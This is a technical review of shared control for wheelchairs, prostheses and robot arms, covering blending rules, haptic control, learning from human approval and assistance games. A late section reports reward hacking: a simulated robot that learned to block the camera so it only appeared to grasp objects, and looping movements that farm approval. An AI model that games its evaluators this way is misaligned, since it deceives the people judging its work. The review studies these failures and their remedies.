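Suppose a powered wheelchair is heading for a pillar. The director steers 30 degrees to the right and the assistant steers 30 degrees to the left. Either command alone would clear the pillar. With *a* = 0.5, the sideways parts of the two commands cancel, and the chair drives straight into the pillar at 87 per cent of its former speed.

Changing *a* helps less than one might expect. Suppose the pillar is a metre ahead and the centre of the chair has to pass at least 50 centimetres to one side of it. The director's command alone would put the chair 58 centimetres to the right. Blending reduces this to 58 × (1 − 2*a*), so the assistant's share has to stay below about 7 per cent. With *a* = 0.3, which may seem modest, the chair passes only 23 centimetres to the right and hits the pillar.

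Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traced the problem to an assumption hidden in the rule. Imagine a graph of how good each possible direction is according to the assistant. If the graph is a bell curve with a single peak, and the designer adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the director's command, then the best compromise is exactly a blend. If *σ* is the variance of the assistant's curve and *γ* sets how loosely the device has to follow the director, the assistant's share comes out as

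*a* = *γ* / (*σ* + *γ*).

With *γ* = 1 and *σ* = 3, *a* is 0.25. A plan that allows less deviation has a narrower curve, which increases the assistant's share.

In front of a pillar, though, the graph has two peaks with a deep valley between them. Blending keeps only one peak, even if the director has just chosen the route at the other. Trautman's alternative keeps all the routes until the director's command arrives, then looks for the path that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the director. A push to the right would then make the right-hand route the best one, instead of pulling the left-hand route into the pillar.

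Song and colleagues accept this diagnosis but argue that methods of this kind often reduce to plain blending in practice, because many of them still model the user's intention as a single bell curve around the current command. They suggest generating several complete routes and blending the user's command only with the route that fits it best. In the pillar example, the command and the chosen route would then both lead past the pillar on the right.

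Work by Oh and colleagues suggests another solution. If one of the robot's sub-policies goes left and another goes right, their disagreement marks a fork, where the director's choice matters most. An assistant could give up most of its share of control there and take it back once the chair has passed the pillar.

Choosing one of the two commands at random is less helpful. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* uses randomness because some commands have no average. A device that can only move in whole steps can't move halfway between "up" and "right", but it can choose "up" 70 per cent of the time and "right" 30 per cent. If the wheelchair chose randomly between left and right 50 times a second, it would follow almost the same straight line as if it averaged the two commands.

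Trautman also objected that many systems that use blending count the director's commands twice. They infer the goal from the commands, plan a movement to that goal, and then blend the plan with the same commands. Trautman calls this statistically unsound, and the result is in fact a distorted estimate of what the director wants. But the criticism leaves out a practical purpose of the second use, which is to give the director some direct influence over the motor even when the inference is wrong.

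### When the device moves against the director

The other failure needs no obstacle. Let the director command +1, the fastest movement to the right, while a confident assistant commands −1 and *a* is 0.8. The device moves at

*u* = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

The device goes left at more than half speed while the director pushes right as hard as possible. The director would need a command of +4 just to stop it, which is more than the joystick or the muscle can produce. When the two commands are full and opposite, the result is 1 − 2*a*, so the device moves against the director whenever *a* is greater than a half.

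The timid rule prevents this if its maximum is below 0.5, at the price of weaker help when the assistant is right. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tried a rule that depends on agreement instead. It measures the angle *θ* between the two commands and sets

*a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos *θ*)).

The value of *a* is 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 0.002 when they are opposed. In the example above, the device would move at +0.995, almost exactly as the director commanded.

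The same rule works badly at the pillar. Swerves of 30 degrees to each side are only 60 degrees apart, which counts as strong agreement in the formula, so *a* is 0.95. The chair swerves 28 degrees to the left and misses the pillar, but it follows the assistant's route with almost no influence from the director. If each partner swerves by 45 degrees, the commands are at right angles, *a* is 0.5, and the chair hits the pillar again. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their blending rules can cause collisions when the person and the policy steer round different sides of an obstacle. They found that users could escape by pushing directly against the policy, because the formula then gives them nearly all the control.

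### Helping before the goal is known

A blending assistant usually waits until it is fairly sure of one goal and then helps with that one. If several objects stand close together, it may not be sure until the hand has almost arrived, by which time there is little left to help with. Javdani and colleagues (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, removed the wait. Their assistant keeps a probability for every goal and chooses the action *u* with the lowest expected cost,

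*p*(*g*₁) *C*(*u*, *g*₁) + *p*(*g*₂) *C*(*u*, *g*₂) + …,

where *C*(*u*, *g*) is the cost of reaching goal *g* if the device starts with action *u*.

In the two-cup example, the cups are 20 centimetres apart and the hand is 40 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them. The assistant chooses between two 20-centimetre movements by comparing the expected distance left to the cup the director wants. Moving straight ahead leaves 22.4 centimetres to either cup, while moving directly towards the right-hand cup leaves 21.2 centimetres to that cup and 25.4 to the other. After one push to the right, the probabilities are 0.56 for the right-hand cup and 0.44 for the left, so the expected remaining distance is 22.4 centimetres for going straight and 23.1 for aiming right. The assistant therefore moves straight ahead, which brings the hand almost 19 centimetres closer to either cup. Aiming right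 becomes better once the probability of the right-hand cup passes about 0.73, as it does after the second push.

Many movements are useful for all the likely goals. For example, the assistant can open the hand or raise the arm above the edge of the table before it is clear which cup to grasp.

The method also works well at the pillar, because it averages penalties rather than movements. Suppose a crash has a penalty of 100, passing on the side the director did not want has a penalty of 5, and the director probably wants to pass on the right.

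| Action | Cost if the director wants left (0.4) | Cost if the director wants right (0.6) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swerve left | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Swerve right | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Go straight | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Going straight, the compromise between the two swerves, has the worst expected outcome of the three because it is disastrous for both goals.

Javdani and colleagues compared this assistant with one that predicted a goal and then blended the person's commands with its own. People finished tasks faster and gave fewer commands with this assistant, but their opinions of the two systems were mixed.

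To find the best sequence of actions, the assistant would have to work out everything it might later learn about the director, which takes too much computation for all but small problems. Javdani and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the goal will become clear after the next step. An assistant that plans this way has no reason to act just to find out what the director wants, such as pausing at a fork to see which way the director pushes. Other designers have made planning manageable by letting the assistant choose only its next step. Trautman argues that an assistant with this restriction cannot help steer through a crowd. One such system could also consider only nine directions, which Trautman says can hurt performance.

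The assistant's choices depend on the costs it is given. If the designer had set the cost of a crash at 1 instead of 100, the assistant in the table would have driven into the pillar.

### Forces on a shared handle

In *haptic shared control*, the person and the machine both apply force to the same steering wheel, joystick or handle. A lane-keeping system in a car, for example, can use a motor on the steering column. The motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the software's target angle, and the driver feels the pull.

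Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 0.2 newton-metres per degree. To hold the wheel 10 degrees away from the software's angle, a driver must apply 2 newton-metres, which is easy. If the designer limits the motor to 3 newton-metres, the resistance stops growing at 15 degrees, and a driver with normal strength can always overcome it.

This is blending by physical means. A driver's arms also act roughly like a spring, which pulls the wheel to the driver's own preferred angle. If the arms have stiffness *k*_d and the motor *k*_a, the wheel comes to rest at the blend of the two angles with

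*a* = *k*_a / (*k*_d + *k*_a).

With stiffnesses of 0.6 and 0.2, the software's share is 0.25. If the driver grips harder and triples the stiffness of the arms, the software's share drops to 0.1. The director can change the arbitration at any moment, without a button and almost without thinking. Through the forces, the driver also feels where the software is heading, and the software can measure how firmly the driver disagrees.

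*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* lists systems that use the second of these signals. In one, a person and an industrial robot arm follow a path together, and the robot changes its share of control according to the force between them. Pilarski and colleagues describe a walking aid by Xu and colleagues that learns from reward how much control to give the person leaning on it. For safety, the aid takes over the speed entirely in some situations.

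Opposing steering inputs still average out when both partners hold the same wheel. If two equally stiff partners pull toward 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right, the wheel stays straight. But both feel the conflict immediately, and one of them can give way before the car reaches an obstacle ahead.

A myoelectric arm has no handle that the wearer and the machine both move, as a driver and an assistance system both move a steering wheel. The wearer's biceps sends a signal to the elbow motor but can't push against it, so tensing it harder only commands more speed. The wearer feels the motor's movement through the socket only after it has begun. A designer who wants the benefits of haptic control therefore has to add feedback, for instance through vibration. The designer also needs a formula to set how much control the wearer has, whereas a driver can take more control by gripping the wheel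 more firmly.

### Steering a trained policy

In all of these arrangements, someone must write down the assistant's goals or plan its movements. A learned assistant instead follows a policy trained on examples or by trial and error. Song and colleagues note that training such a policy with real users takes a lot of their time, so some researchers use simulated users, which may not behave like real ones.

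One newer approach corrects the user's command instead of blending it with another. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, here competent movements. The software adds noise to the user's command, and the model cleans it up. As more noise is added, the result moves further from the original command, until it is whatever a competent operator would typically do. The amount of noise therefore has much the same role as *a*.

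Zhou and colleagues started from a general robot policy that already existed. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, can carry out many household tasks but often fail when an object isn't where it was in the training data. In SAPS, the person watches the robot work and pushes a joystick when something goes wrong. The policy needs no retraining. Zhou and colleagues tested three rules for combining the two commands:

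- *Takeover* gives the person full control whenever the joystick moves.
- *Equal blending* sets *a* to 0.5 whenever the joystick moves.
- *Agreement-based blending* uses the formula with the angle between the commands.

Under all three, the policy has full control when the person does nothing. In Sherstan's arrangement, by contrast, the arm stops when the user is passive. A robot across the room can reasonably continue while its user rests, but a prosthesis with the same default would move by itself whenever the wearer relaxed.

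The gripper is handled separately because blending an "open" command with a "close" command could make it drop a cup. Once the person opens or closes the gripper, the policy can't reverse that action on the real robot for five seconds.

Fourteen people without disabilities used the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam. The tasks with the real arm were stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. Each person tried every method three times per task without knowing which one was active. Workload is a score from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire, and lower is better.

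| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three rules did significantly better than the person alone, and people had to intervene less than half of the time. In simulation, only agreement-based blending did significantly better. Equal blending gave no benefit there, probably because one task required people to push directly against the policy for a long time, and with *a* = 0.5, opposite commands of equal strength cancel out.

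The policy succeeded in one attempt in twelve by itself, but it roughly doubled people's success on the real arm when they could correct it. Further tests with two expert users help explain why. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a packet of cream cheese in a basket. When the researchers moved the packet 15 centimetres or more from its usual place, the policy's success fell to 22.9 per cent, but with an expert's corrections it was above 93 per cent. The policy could still grasp and carry the packet once someone had brought the arm back to a position that resembled its training.

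How much this helps depends on how hard the robot is to control directly. In another set of simulated tasks, an expert alone succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, slightly more than with any of the three rules, but took 46 seconds on average, compared with 11 to 13 seconds with the rules. With the real robot, people who had to work through a webcam had more to gain from blending than an expert who stood in the same room and so could judge depth. That expert succeeded every time with direct control, 98.3 per cent of the time with agreement-based blending and 93.3 per cent with equal blending.

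Only one participant was from the main group that assistive robots are meant for. He was 40, had lived with quadriplegia for 20 years, and used his remaining shoulder movement to operate large joysticks at home. Shared control cut his task times by 16.9 per cent in simulation and 15.5 per cent on the real arm, where his success rate did not change. But he rated the workload on the real arm at 36.7 to 44.2 for the three shared methods, compared with 27.5 for direct control. He was a very experienced robot operator, had no training with the shared methods, and did not know which one was active. His scores may reflect his expertise more than his disability, but a single case cannot separate the two.

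SAPS does not estimate the policy's confidence. If the policy strongly favors a wrong action, the only safeguard is for the person to notice and counter it in time. This is harder for someone who controls the device with a pair of noisy muscle signals instead of a joystick.

### Copilots for brain signals

People who control a device with recorded brain activity have an even poorer channel, particularly if the electrodes are on the scalp rather than in the brain. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, gave such users a learned assistant, or copilot. Four participants, one paralysed and three with no motor impairment, moved a cursor to targets on a screen and used a robot arm to move blocks. The software first decoded the intended movement from the scalp signals. The copilot then used information about the task, including camera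 images of the blocks, to infer the goal and help the user reach it.

With the copilot, the participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the previous rate. He also moved the blocks with the robot arm, which he could not do without assistance. The second result is more striking, but more of it may be due to the copilot. If a camera has found the blocks and software can do the grasping, the user has to do little more than choose a block and a destination. That may be the right division for someone with no other way to move an object, but the result is much less informative about how well people can control an arm with scalp signals. The participant was also paralysed from the waist down, so he did not need a robot to replace the use of his arms.

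### Sharing the fingers of a bionic hand

In *Shared human-machine control of an intelligent bionic hand*, Trout and colleagues (2025) at the University of Utah worked with the intended users of a prosthetic hand. They fitted a commercial hand with sensors that detect both pressure and nearby objects. When the hand approaches a cup, the software moves each finger until it touches the surface. The wearer opens and closes the hand with muscle signals from the forearm. The system combines the wearer's and the software's commands in a weighted sum whose weights change.

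This arrangement combines several of the divisions. The wearer decides when to grasp and how hard, the software controls the individual fingers, and each motor receives a blend of the two commands. This suits the available signals, because a wearer can easily signal "close" but has no spare muscle to signal that the ring finger should travel a centimetre farther than the thumb.

Participants with below-elbow amputations and participants with intact arms used the hand. Shared control made their grip more secure and precise, and it reduced the mental effort of grasping. Unlike Sherstan's experiment and the main SAPS study, this one included people who would actually wear such a hand. The task is also easy for an assistant, because once the wearer has begun to close the hand around a cup, the goal is hardly in doubt, and almost everyone wants all the fingers to touch the cup. An above-elbow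 wearer also has to share control of the elbow and wrist, and the goal of those movements is often unclear.

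## How the director teaches the assistant its goals

Suppose a wearer carries every full cup at 10 centimetres a second. After a week, an assistant could predict that speed almost perfectly. But the wearer may move slowly only because the cup tilts as their elbow bends and they can't level it at the same time. Once the assistant controls the wrist, 30 centimetres a second might be safe. An assistant that kept to the old speed would then serve the wearer badly, even though its prediction was correct.

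The director's goals are a ranking of outcomes, including some they have never managed to produce, but a forecast describes only what they do with their present abilities. The same behaviour also fits many rankings. Someone who carries cups slowly may hate spills or may be sparing a tired muscle, and watching them carry more cups slowly won't show which. Some assistants adjust their behaviour to the director's responses without inferring a cost function. Assistants that do infer one need another kind of evidence from the director, and the simplest kind is approval.

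### From approval to shorthand

In 2017, Pilarski and colleagues imagined a director and an assistant who begin with no agreed signals and build up a language in four stages:

1. *Approval.* The director can only reward or punish what the arm does.
2. *Learned values.* The assistant learns which facial expressions, gestures and tones of voice tend to come before reward or punishment. The director no longer has to deliver each reward by hand.
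3. *Commands.* With these reactions as feedback, the director teaches simple instructions, such as pointing or a signal to change joints.
4. *Shorthand.* The partners combine commands into larger units. One word might come to stand for all the movements of pouring coffee.

Each later stage has much less evidence behind it. Researchers have trained arm controllers by approval, mostly in simulation, and one small experiment covers the second stage. For prostheses, the last two stages are conjecture, and Mathewson and colleagues called the whole progression "hypothetical" in 2022. The closest work to the third stage is by Blumberg and colleagues, who taught a simulated dog sequences of actions and linked them to spoken cues by clicker training, which uses only positive signals. Knox and Stone (2009) pointed out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that Blumberg's group did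 not evaluate the method against an explicit measure of performance.

### Interactive shaping

Knox and Stone gave the first stage its standard formulation. A person watches an agent act and occasionally sends it a positive or negative number, which is its only reward. The agent has to find the policy that is best by a standard the person understands but the agent cannot observe. Knox and Stone called this the *shaping problem*, after the psychologists' term for training an animal by rewarding successively closer approximations to the desired behaviour.

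TAMER learns a model *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) of how much the trainer will approve of action *a* in state *s*. When feedback *h* arrives, the software corrects the model by a fraction of the error *h* − *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*). It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. If the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER leaves the model unchanged, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

TAMER treats the trainer's signal as a label for the action, so the agent can learn from it much as a classifier learns from labelled examples. It doesn't add up future rewards as a reinforcement learner does, because an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences. For example, a trainer might approve when the wrist turns early because they know the grasp will need it. TAMER also needs little random experimentation, because repeated disapproval eventually lowers a bad action's rating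 below that of some alternative. This fails if the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists.

Judging the arm's movements has an advantage over demonstrating them for a wearer with two muscle signals. The wearer can't move three joints at once to show the arm what they want, but they can recognize a good movement.

Knox and Stone reported in *TAMER* that their Tetris agents cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned alone. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues replaced TAMER's simple model of the trainer with a deep neural network that could learn from screen images. With 15 minutes of feedback, their agent outperformed people at an Atari bowling game. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a later system, DQN-TAMER, which trains one agent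 on human approval and another on the task's own score, then averages their policies.

### An arm trained by approval

In 2011, the Alberta group applied approval to myoelectric control, but treated it as a reward to accumulate. Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues used a simulated small robot arm in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. They had recorded four muscle groups in an able-bodied person's arm while the person reached, relaxed and pulled back, with ten seconds between signals. The controller had to turn the recordings into elbow and wrist speeds that moved the simulated arm to the matching position.

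An *actor-critic* learner has two parts. The *actor* is the policy. For each joint and state it holds an average speed *μ* and a spread *σ*, and it draws a speed at random from the bell curve that these describe. The *critic* is a general value function that forecasts future approval. Every 5 milliseconds of recorded data, the software went through the same steps:

1. It described the state by the two joint angles and two muscle signals, coded as about 4.6 million features, of which 101 were active.
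2. The actor drew a speed *a* for each joint, and the arm moved.
3. The software read the reward *r*, which was 0.5 if the user pressed the approval key, −0.5 for the disapproval key and 0 otherwise.
4. The critic computed its error, *δ* = *r* + *γv*(*s*′) − *v*(*s*), where *s*′ is the new state, and corrected its forecast.
5. The actor changed *μ* in proportion to *δ*(*a* − *μ*). A speed that turned out better than expected pulls the average towards itself, and one that turned out worse pushes it away.
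6. The actor adjusted *σ* in the direction of *δ*[(*a* − *μ*)²/*σ*² − 1]. Good results near the average narrow the spread, and good results far from it widen the spread.

Suppose that, on a scale from −1,023 to 1,023, the average elbow speed is 100, the spread is 50 and the actor draws 140. The critic's forecast is 2.0 before and after the movement, and the user approves, which gives a reward of 0.5. With *γ* = 0.99, *δ* is 0.5 + 1.98 − 2.0 = 0.48. At the published step size, and ignoring eligibility traces, the average rises by 0.01 × 0.48 × 40, about 0.2. One press changes the average very little, so the learner needs many updates.

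The user saw the arm with its target position superimposed and trained each joint alone, then both together. This took 300,000 updates and less than ten minutes of the user's time. When tested on muscle recordings from a different day, the arm stayed on target for most of the test. The spread fell from 1,023 to below 1 for the relaxed position, but only to below 400 for the retracted one, where the arm still jittered. Some positions were consistently a little off because the user had accepted them during training. Pilarski and colleagues took this as a sign that the controller reflected the user's personal preference.

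This showed that a person can train a myoelectric controller without describing the task to it. But the muscle signals were recordings and could not change in response to the arm, so nobody was yet steering the arm and judging it at the same time.

In *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards*, Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2017) applied the same family of methods to a simulated arm with muscles. People without neurological impairments watched animations of the arm reaching and rewarded its movements. The researchers' eventual aim was a controller for the electrical stimulation that moves paralysed arms.

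### Steering and judging at once

Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, moved to a physical robot and live muscle signals. Their participant, a healthy 28-year-old man, worked with a small humanoid robot called Nao. A fixed program bent and straightened the robot's right elbow. The man tensed and relaxed his wrist in time with it, and an actor-critic learner used his muscle signal to make the left elbow copy the right one. He could also press keys to reward or punish the robot.

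The researchers measured the average angle between the left elbow and its target under four kinds of reward:

- a fixed task reward of 1 within 0.1 radians of the target (about 6 degrees) and −0.5 elsewhere;
- a graded task reward, with a penalty that grew with the error;
- human reward only;
- human reward added to the fixed task reward.

Human reward by itself gave the largest errors. In simulation, adding it to the fixed task reward gave smaller errors than the fixed reward alone. On the real robot, the error with the combined reward fell within the range of the simulated runs. In a typical run with the combined reward, the elbow followed its target closely after about 15,000 updates, or seven and a half minutes.

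Mathewson and Pilarski concluded that feedback could improve performance but demanded more attention from the user. They based this conclusion on results from one man and did not measure mental load.

In a larger follow-up, *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017), 13 people steered a simulated Nao robot, judged it, or did both. The final errors did not differ significantly, even when people only steered and gave no approval. The robot also received a graded task reward, which probably left little for approval to add. Some participants did worse when they had to steer and judge, and several said it was hard to concentrate on both.

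People pressed fewer keys to give feedback while the target was moving, because they were busy correcting their muscle signal, and resumed once it was still. If wearers do the same, an arm learning to lift a cup will get plenty of approval for holding it but very little for lifting it.

### Reading approval from a face

People can give feedback with their faces while both hands are busy. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) tested this with a simulated hand that had to choose a grip and then advance towards an object. If the user disliked the grip, they pressed a button, which took 5 points from the learner and sent the hand back to the start.

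One learner received the identity of the current grip and object, while the other received only the positions of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, taken from a webcam. The same trained user worked with both learners without knowing which was active, and was instructed to make clear, repeatable expressions.

When every object was new, the face-reading learner needed an average of 137.4 button presses for 15 objects, or about 9 per object, while the other learner needed 623.6, or about 42 per object. The face-reading learner learned to change grips until the user looked pleased and then go ahead. It did not learn which grip suited which object, because it had no information about the objects or the grips. With only two grips, the other learner did better because it could memorize the right answers.

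The comparison with new objects also put the ordinary learner at a disadvantage. The correct grip was the one whose width matched the object, but the learner received each object's identity number instead of its width. Because each number appeared only once, it couldn't help the learner choose a grip for the next object.

Face valuing therefore taught the assistant how to prompt the director for feedback, but the director has to give it every time. Outside the laboratory, a wearer might also set the hand in motion by smiling at a friend.

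*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats an expression as immediate approval, as TAMER would, rather than as a sign of future reward. It also describes an earlier robot by Broekens, which learned faster with the help of its trainer's facial expressions. Broekens put nine stickers on the trainer's face to help the software and gave each expression a fixed value, whereas Veeriah and colleagues had the learner learn what the expressions meant.

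### Richer lessons

A button press doesn't show what was wrong with a movement. In *CueLearner* (2025), the trainer instead picks from a few choices that indicate how to improve the action. For a wrist, these might be "further" and "less far". This takes little more effort than giving approval, and the trainer doesn't have to know the best action.

Demonstrations give the assistant even more information. Vasan (2017) had three able-bodied people train a prosthetic arm to bend the wrist, rotate it and open or close the hand in one coordinated movement. A person who has lost one arm can often demonstrate the desired movement with the other. *OHP-RL* (2026) learns from the moments when a person takes over from a robot. It uses these corrections as a reference to shape the policy rather than as examples to copy, because people's corrections can be poor.

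### The assistance game

A controller trained by reward treats approval as the goal. In an *assistance game*, approval is only evidence about the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With the director as one player and the assistant as the other, the game consists of:

- a set of states *s*;
- a set of actions for each player, *a*_d and *a*_a;
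- a rule that gives the probability of the next state after both have acted;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*_d, *a*_a; *θ*), where *θ* stands for what the director values;
- starting probabilities for the state and for *θ*;
- a discount factor *γ*.

Both players try to maximize the same expected sum of discounted rewards, but only the director knows *θ*. The assistant has no goal of its own, so a motor's temperature matters only as far as it matters to the director. The assistant also has some reason to accept being stopped, because the director's decision to stop it is evidence about *θ*.

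The director's best action in this game may differ from their best action alone. Suppose there are ten cups to carry. The director carries the first, which is empty, and the assistant then carries the other nine, which are full. The director is either in a hurry or careful, and the costs per cup are:

| | Director in a hurry | Careful director |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty cup, fast | 1 | 1 |
| Empty cup, slow | 2 | 2 |
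| Full cup, fast | 1 | 6 |
| Full cup, slow | 2 | 2 |

The assistant initially assigns a 90 per cent probability to the director being in a hurry. A careful director who thinks only about the first cup will carry it fast, since nothing can spill. A hurried director would do the same, so the assistant learns nothing from it. The assistant calculates an expected penalty of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 for carrying a full cup fast and 2 for carrying it slowly, so it carries all nine full cups fast. The careful director's total penalty is 1 + 9 × 6 = 55.

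If the careful director carries the empty cup slowly instead, the assistant can infer that this director is careful and carry the rest slowly too. The total is 2 + 9 × 2 = 20. The director gives up one point on the first cup and saves 36 on the others.

This works only if the assistant expects to be taught. Carrying an empty cup slowly would be a mistake for either kind of director working alone, so an assistant that assumes people act as if they were alone could not explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a director who acts optimally in isolation can be a poor partner in such a game.

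They also showed that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, with the assistant's beliefs about *θ* as part of the state. That problem is still far too large to solve exactly when there are many possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) approached it by combining a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the reward with the kind of search that the program AlphaZero uses to play chess and Go. Their assistant helps people build structures in the video game Minecraft, where the goal can be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ designs. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation or by ordinary reinforcement learning and significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building.

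This is a great advance on the example with two kinds of director and ten cups. But in the game, a misplaced block stays where it is until someone removes it, and the player's commands contain no muscle noise. The game also assumes that the director knows what they want and that the designer's range of possible values includes it. If the assistant gives careful directors a probability of zero, it will not change its behaviour however many slow lifts it observes.

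### Approval that comes late or out of habit

The 13 people in the study took about 0.66 seconds to react when the target moved. An elbow turning at 60 degrees a second travels about 40 degrees in that time, so the user's approval may reach the controller when the arm is in quite a different position.

The 2011 and 2016 experiments tried to make up for the delay between an action and its reward by carrying each reward over to the following updates. But in the formula as both papers print it, only 1 per cent of the reward remains after one update, and almost nothing after two. The eligibility traces, which credit earlier actions, fall to a quarter of a per cent within five updates. The learners probably still worked because the arm had to hold its positions for some time, so it was in much the same state when a late key press arrived.

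Knox and Stone proposed spreading each signal backwards over recent actions, using what psychologists know about human reaction times. An action from half a second ago would then get more of the credit than one the trainer has barely had time to see.

They also suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but had not tested this. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for the effect in ratings from 50 people who had guided agents through three video games. The same person often gave very different ratings to similar-looking behaviour, especially in the two games that required exploration. Rising standards would produce this pattern, but lapses of attention could too.

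Their remedy is to compare ratings only with others from the same five seconds. Ten ratings in that time make 45 pairs, and the software treats a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale. It then fits a reward *r* to the comparisons, so that the probability of preferring behaviour *A* to behaviour *B* is

e^*r*(*A*) / (e^*r*(*A*) + e^*r*(*B*)).

A slow change in the trainer's standards hardly affects these comparisons. The method outperformed models fitted to raw ratings when the feedback was good. A version that pooled the models of all the raters was more robust, and in the harder games it beat expert-designed rewards. Pooling makes sense for a game in which everyone wants the same outcome, but for a prosthesis it could average away the personal preferences the director is trying to teach.

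Silence is another problem, because the 2011 controller counts it as a reward of zero. Someone who stops pressing because the arm now works well therefore gives the same signal as someone who has stopped approving. Pilarski and colleagues expected the controller to respond to the drop in reward by experimenting more, and warned that inconsistent rewards could spoil a good policy. They suggested freezing the policy after training, but preferred to find a way to keep the reward consistent when the person gives less feedback. TAMER ignores silence, so it avoids this particular problem.

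People may also approve of a change that did not help. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether users can tell when their feedback has improved a policy.

### Movements that please but fail

Suppose the wearer presses the approval key whenever the hand moves closer to a cup, does nothing when it backs away, and gives 5 points for the final grasp, which ends the task. Each approach earns 1 point. If *γ* is 0.99, a hand that moves forwards and backwards forever collects

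1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …,

or about 50 points, which is ten times the value of the grasp. With *γ* = 0.5, the loop is worth only 1.3 points and the grasp wins.

Knox and Stone, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied this problem of *positive circuits* in six experiments. They found that trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward, which encourages such loops in tasks that end at a goal. For those tasks they recommended a learner that looks only a short way ahead. Learners could safely look further ahead if the task continued after the goal, because reaching it no longer stopped the reward.

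Another remedy is to penalise retreats. The designer gives each state a score that rises as the hand nears the cup, and rewards only the change in score (with the new score discounted by *γ*). A trip forwards and back then earns nothing overall. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding rewards of this form to a task does not change which policies are best. Mathewson and Pilarski suggested using this method with human feedback in 2016 but did not try it. A person pressing a key doesn't track scores this precisely, so software would have to convert the presses into scores.

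A person may also approve a movement that only looks right. In 2017, OpenAI reported on training a simulated robot to grasp objects, using people's judgements of video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A prosthetic hand might learn a grip that looks firm but lets a cup slip, particularly if the wearer can't feel what the hand touches. A slip sensor would add a measure of success that doesn't depend on how the grip looks. The Nao experiment gives some support for combining approval with such a measure, since approval worked better with a task reward than alone.

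### Help that replaces the patient's effort

After a stroke, some people practise arm movements with a robot that supports the arm. A patient may approve when the robot makes a lift easy, but they need to use their own muscles to recover.

Suppose a lift takes 10 newtons of force, with the patient supplying 6 and the robot 4. If the patient eases off to 5, the arm sags a little, and an adaptive robot learns to supply 5. The arm is back on course and the lift looks as good as before. If this keeps happening, the robot will eventually do all the work. Neither the patient's approval nor the accuracy of the movement would reveal the problem.

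In *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Motor Recovery After Stroke*, Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008) observed this "slacking" in people who had had strokes. To counter it, they made the robot's force decay whenever the errors were small. If the robot supplies 4 newtons and that force shrinks by 5 per cent after a good lift, the patient has to supply another 0.2 newtons next time or the arm will sag. Patients contributed more effort with this rule than without it. The experiments measured effort during training, so they are not evidence that the patients recovered more movement.

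## What happens when both adapt and their goals differ

The stroke patient who eased off and the robot that supplied more force were adjusting to each other, with a result nobody intended. In *co-adaptation*, both partners learn at the same time, each in response to the other.

Each learner's best action depends on what the other does, and both are still adapting. Mathematicians call this a *game*, even if the players aren't rivals. In an assistance game, both players share one reward. In a *general-sum* game, each player has its own cost function, and the two functions favour different outcomes without being exact opposites. For example, an arm designed to protect its motor and a wearer who cares about the coffee are in a general-sum game.

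### Where play can settle

An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices at which play can come to rest. There are several kinds, because players can take more or less of each other's behaviour into account:

- *Nash equilibrium.* Each player does the best it can given what the other is doing now, so neither gains by changing alone.
- *Stackelberg equilibrium.* One player, the leader, knows how the other will respond to each action. The leader picks the action that turns out best after the response, and the follower simply responds.
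- *Reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.* The leader commits to a rule for responding instead of a single action. The follower picks the best action available under that rule, and the leader has designed the rule so that this is the action the leader wants.
- *Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.* Each player has a model of how the other responds. Both models are correct, and each player's own rule is the best one given its model.

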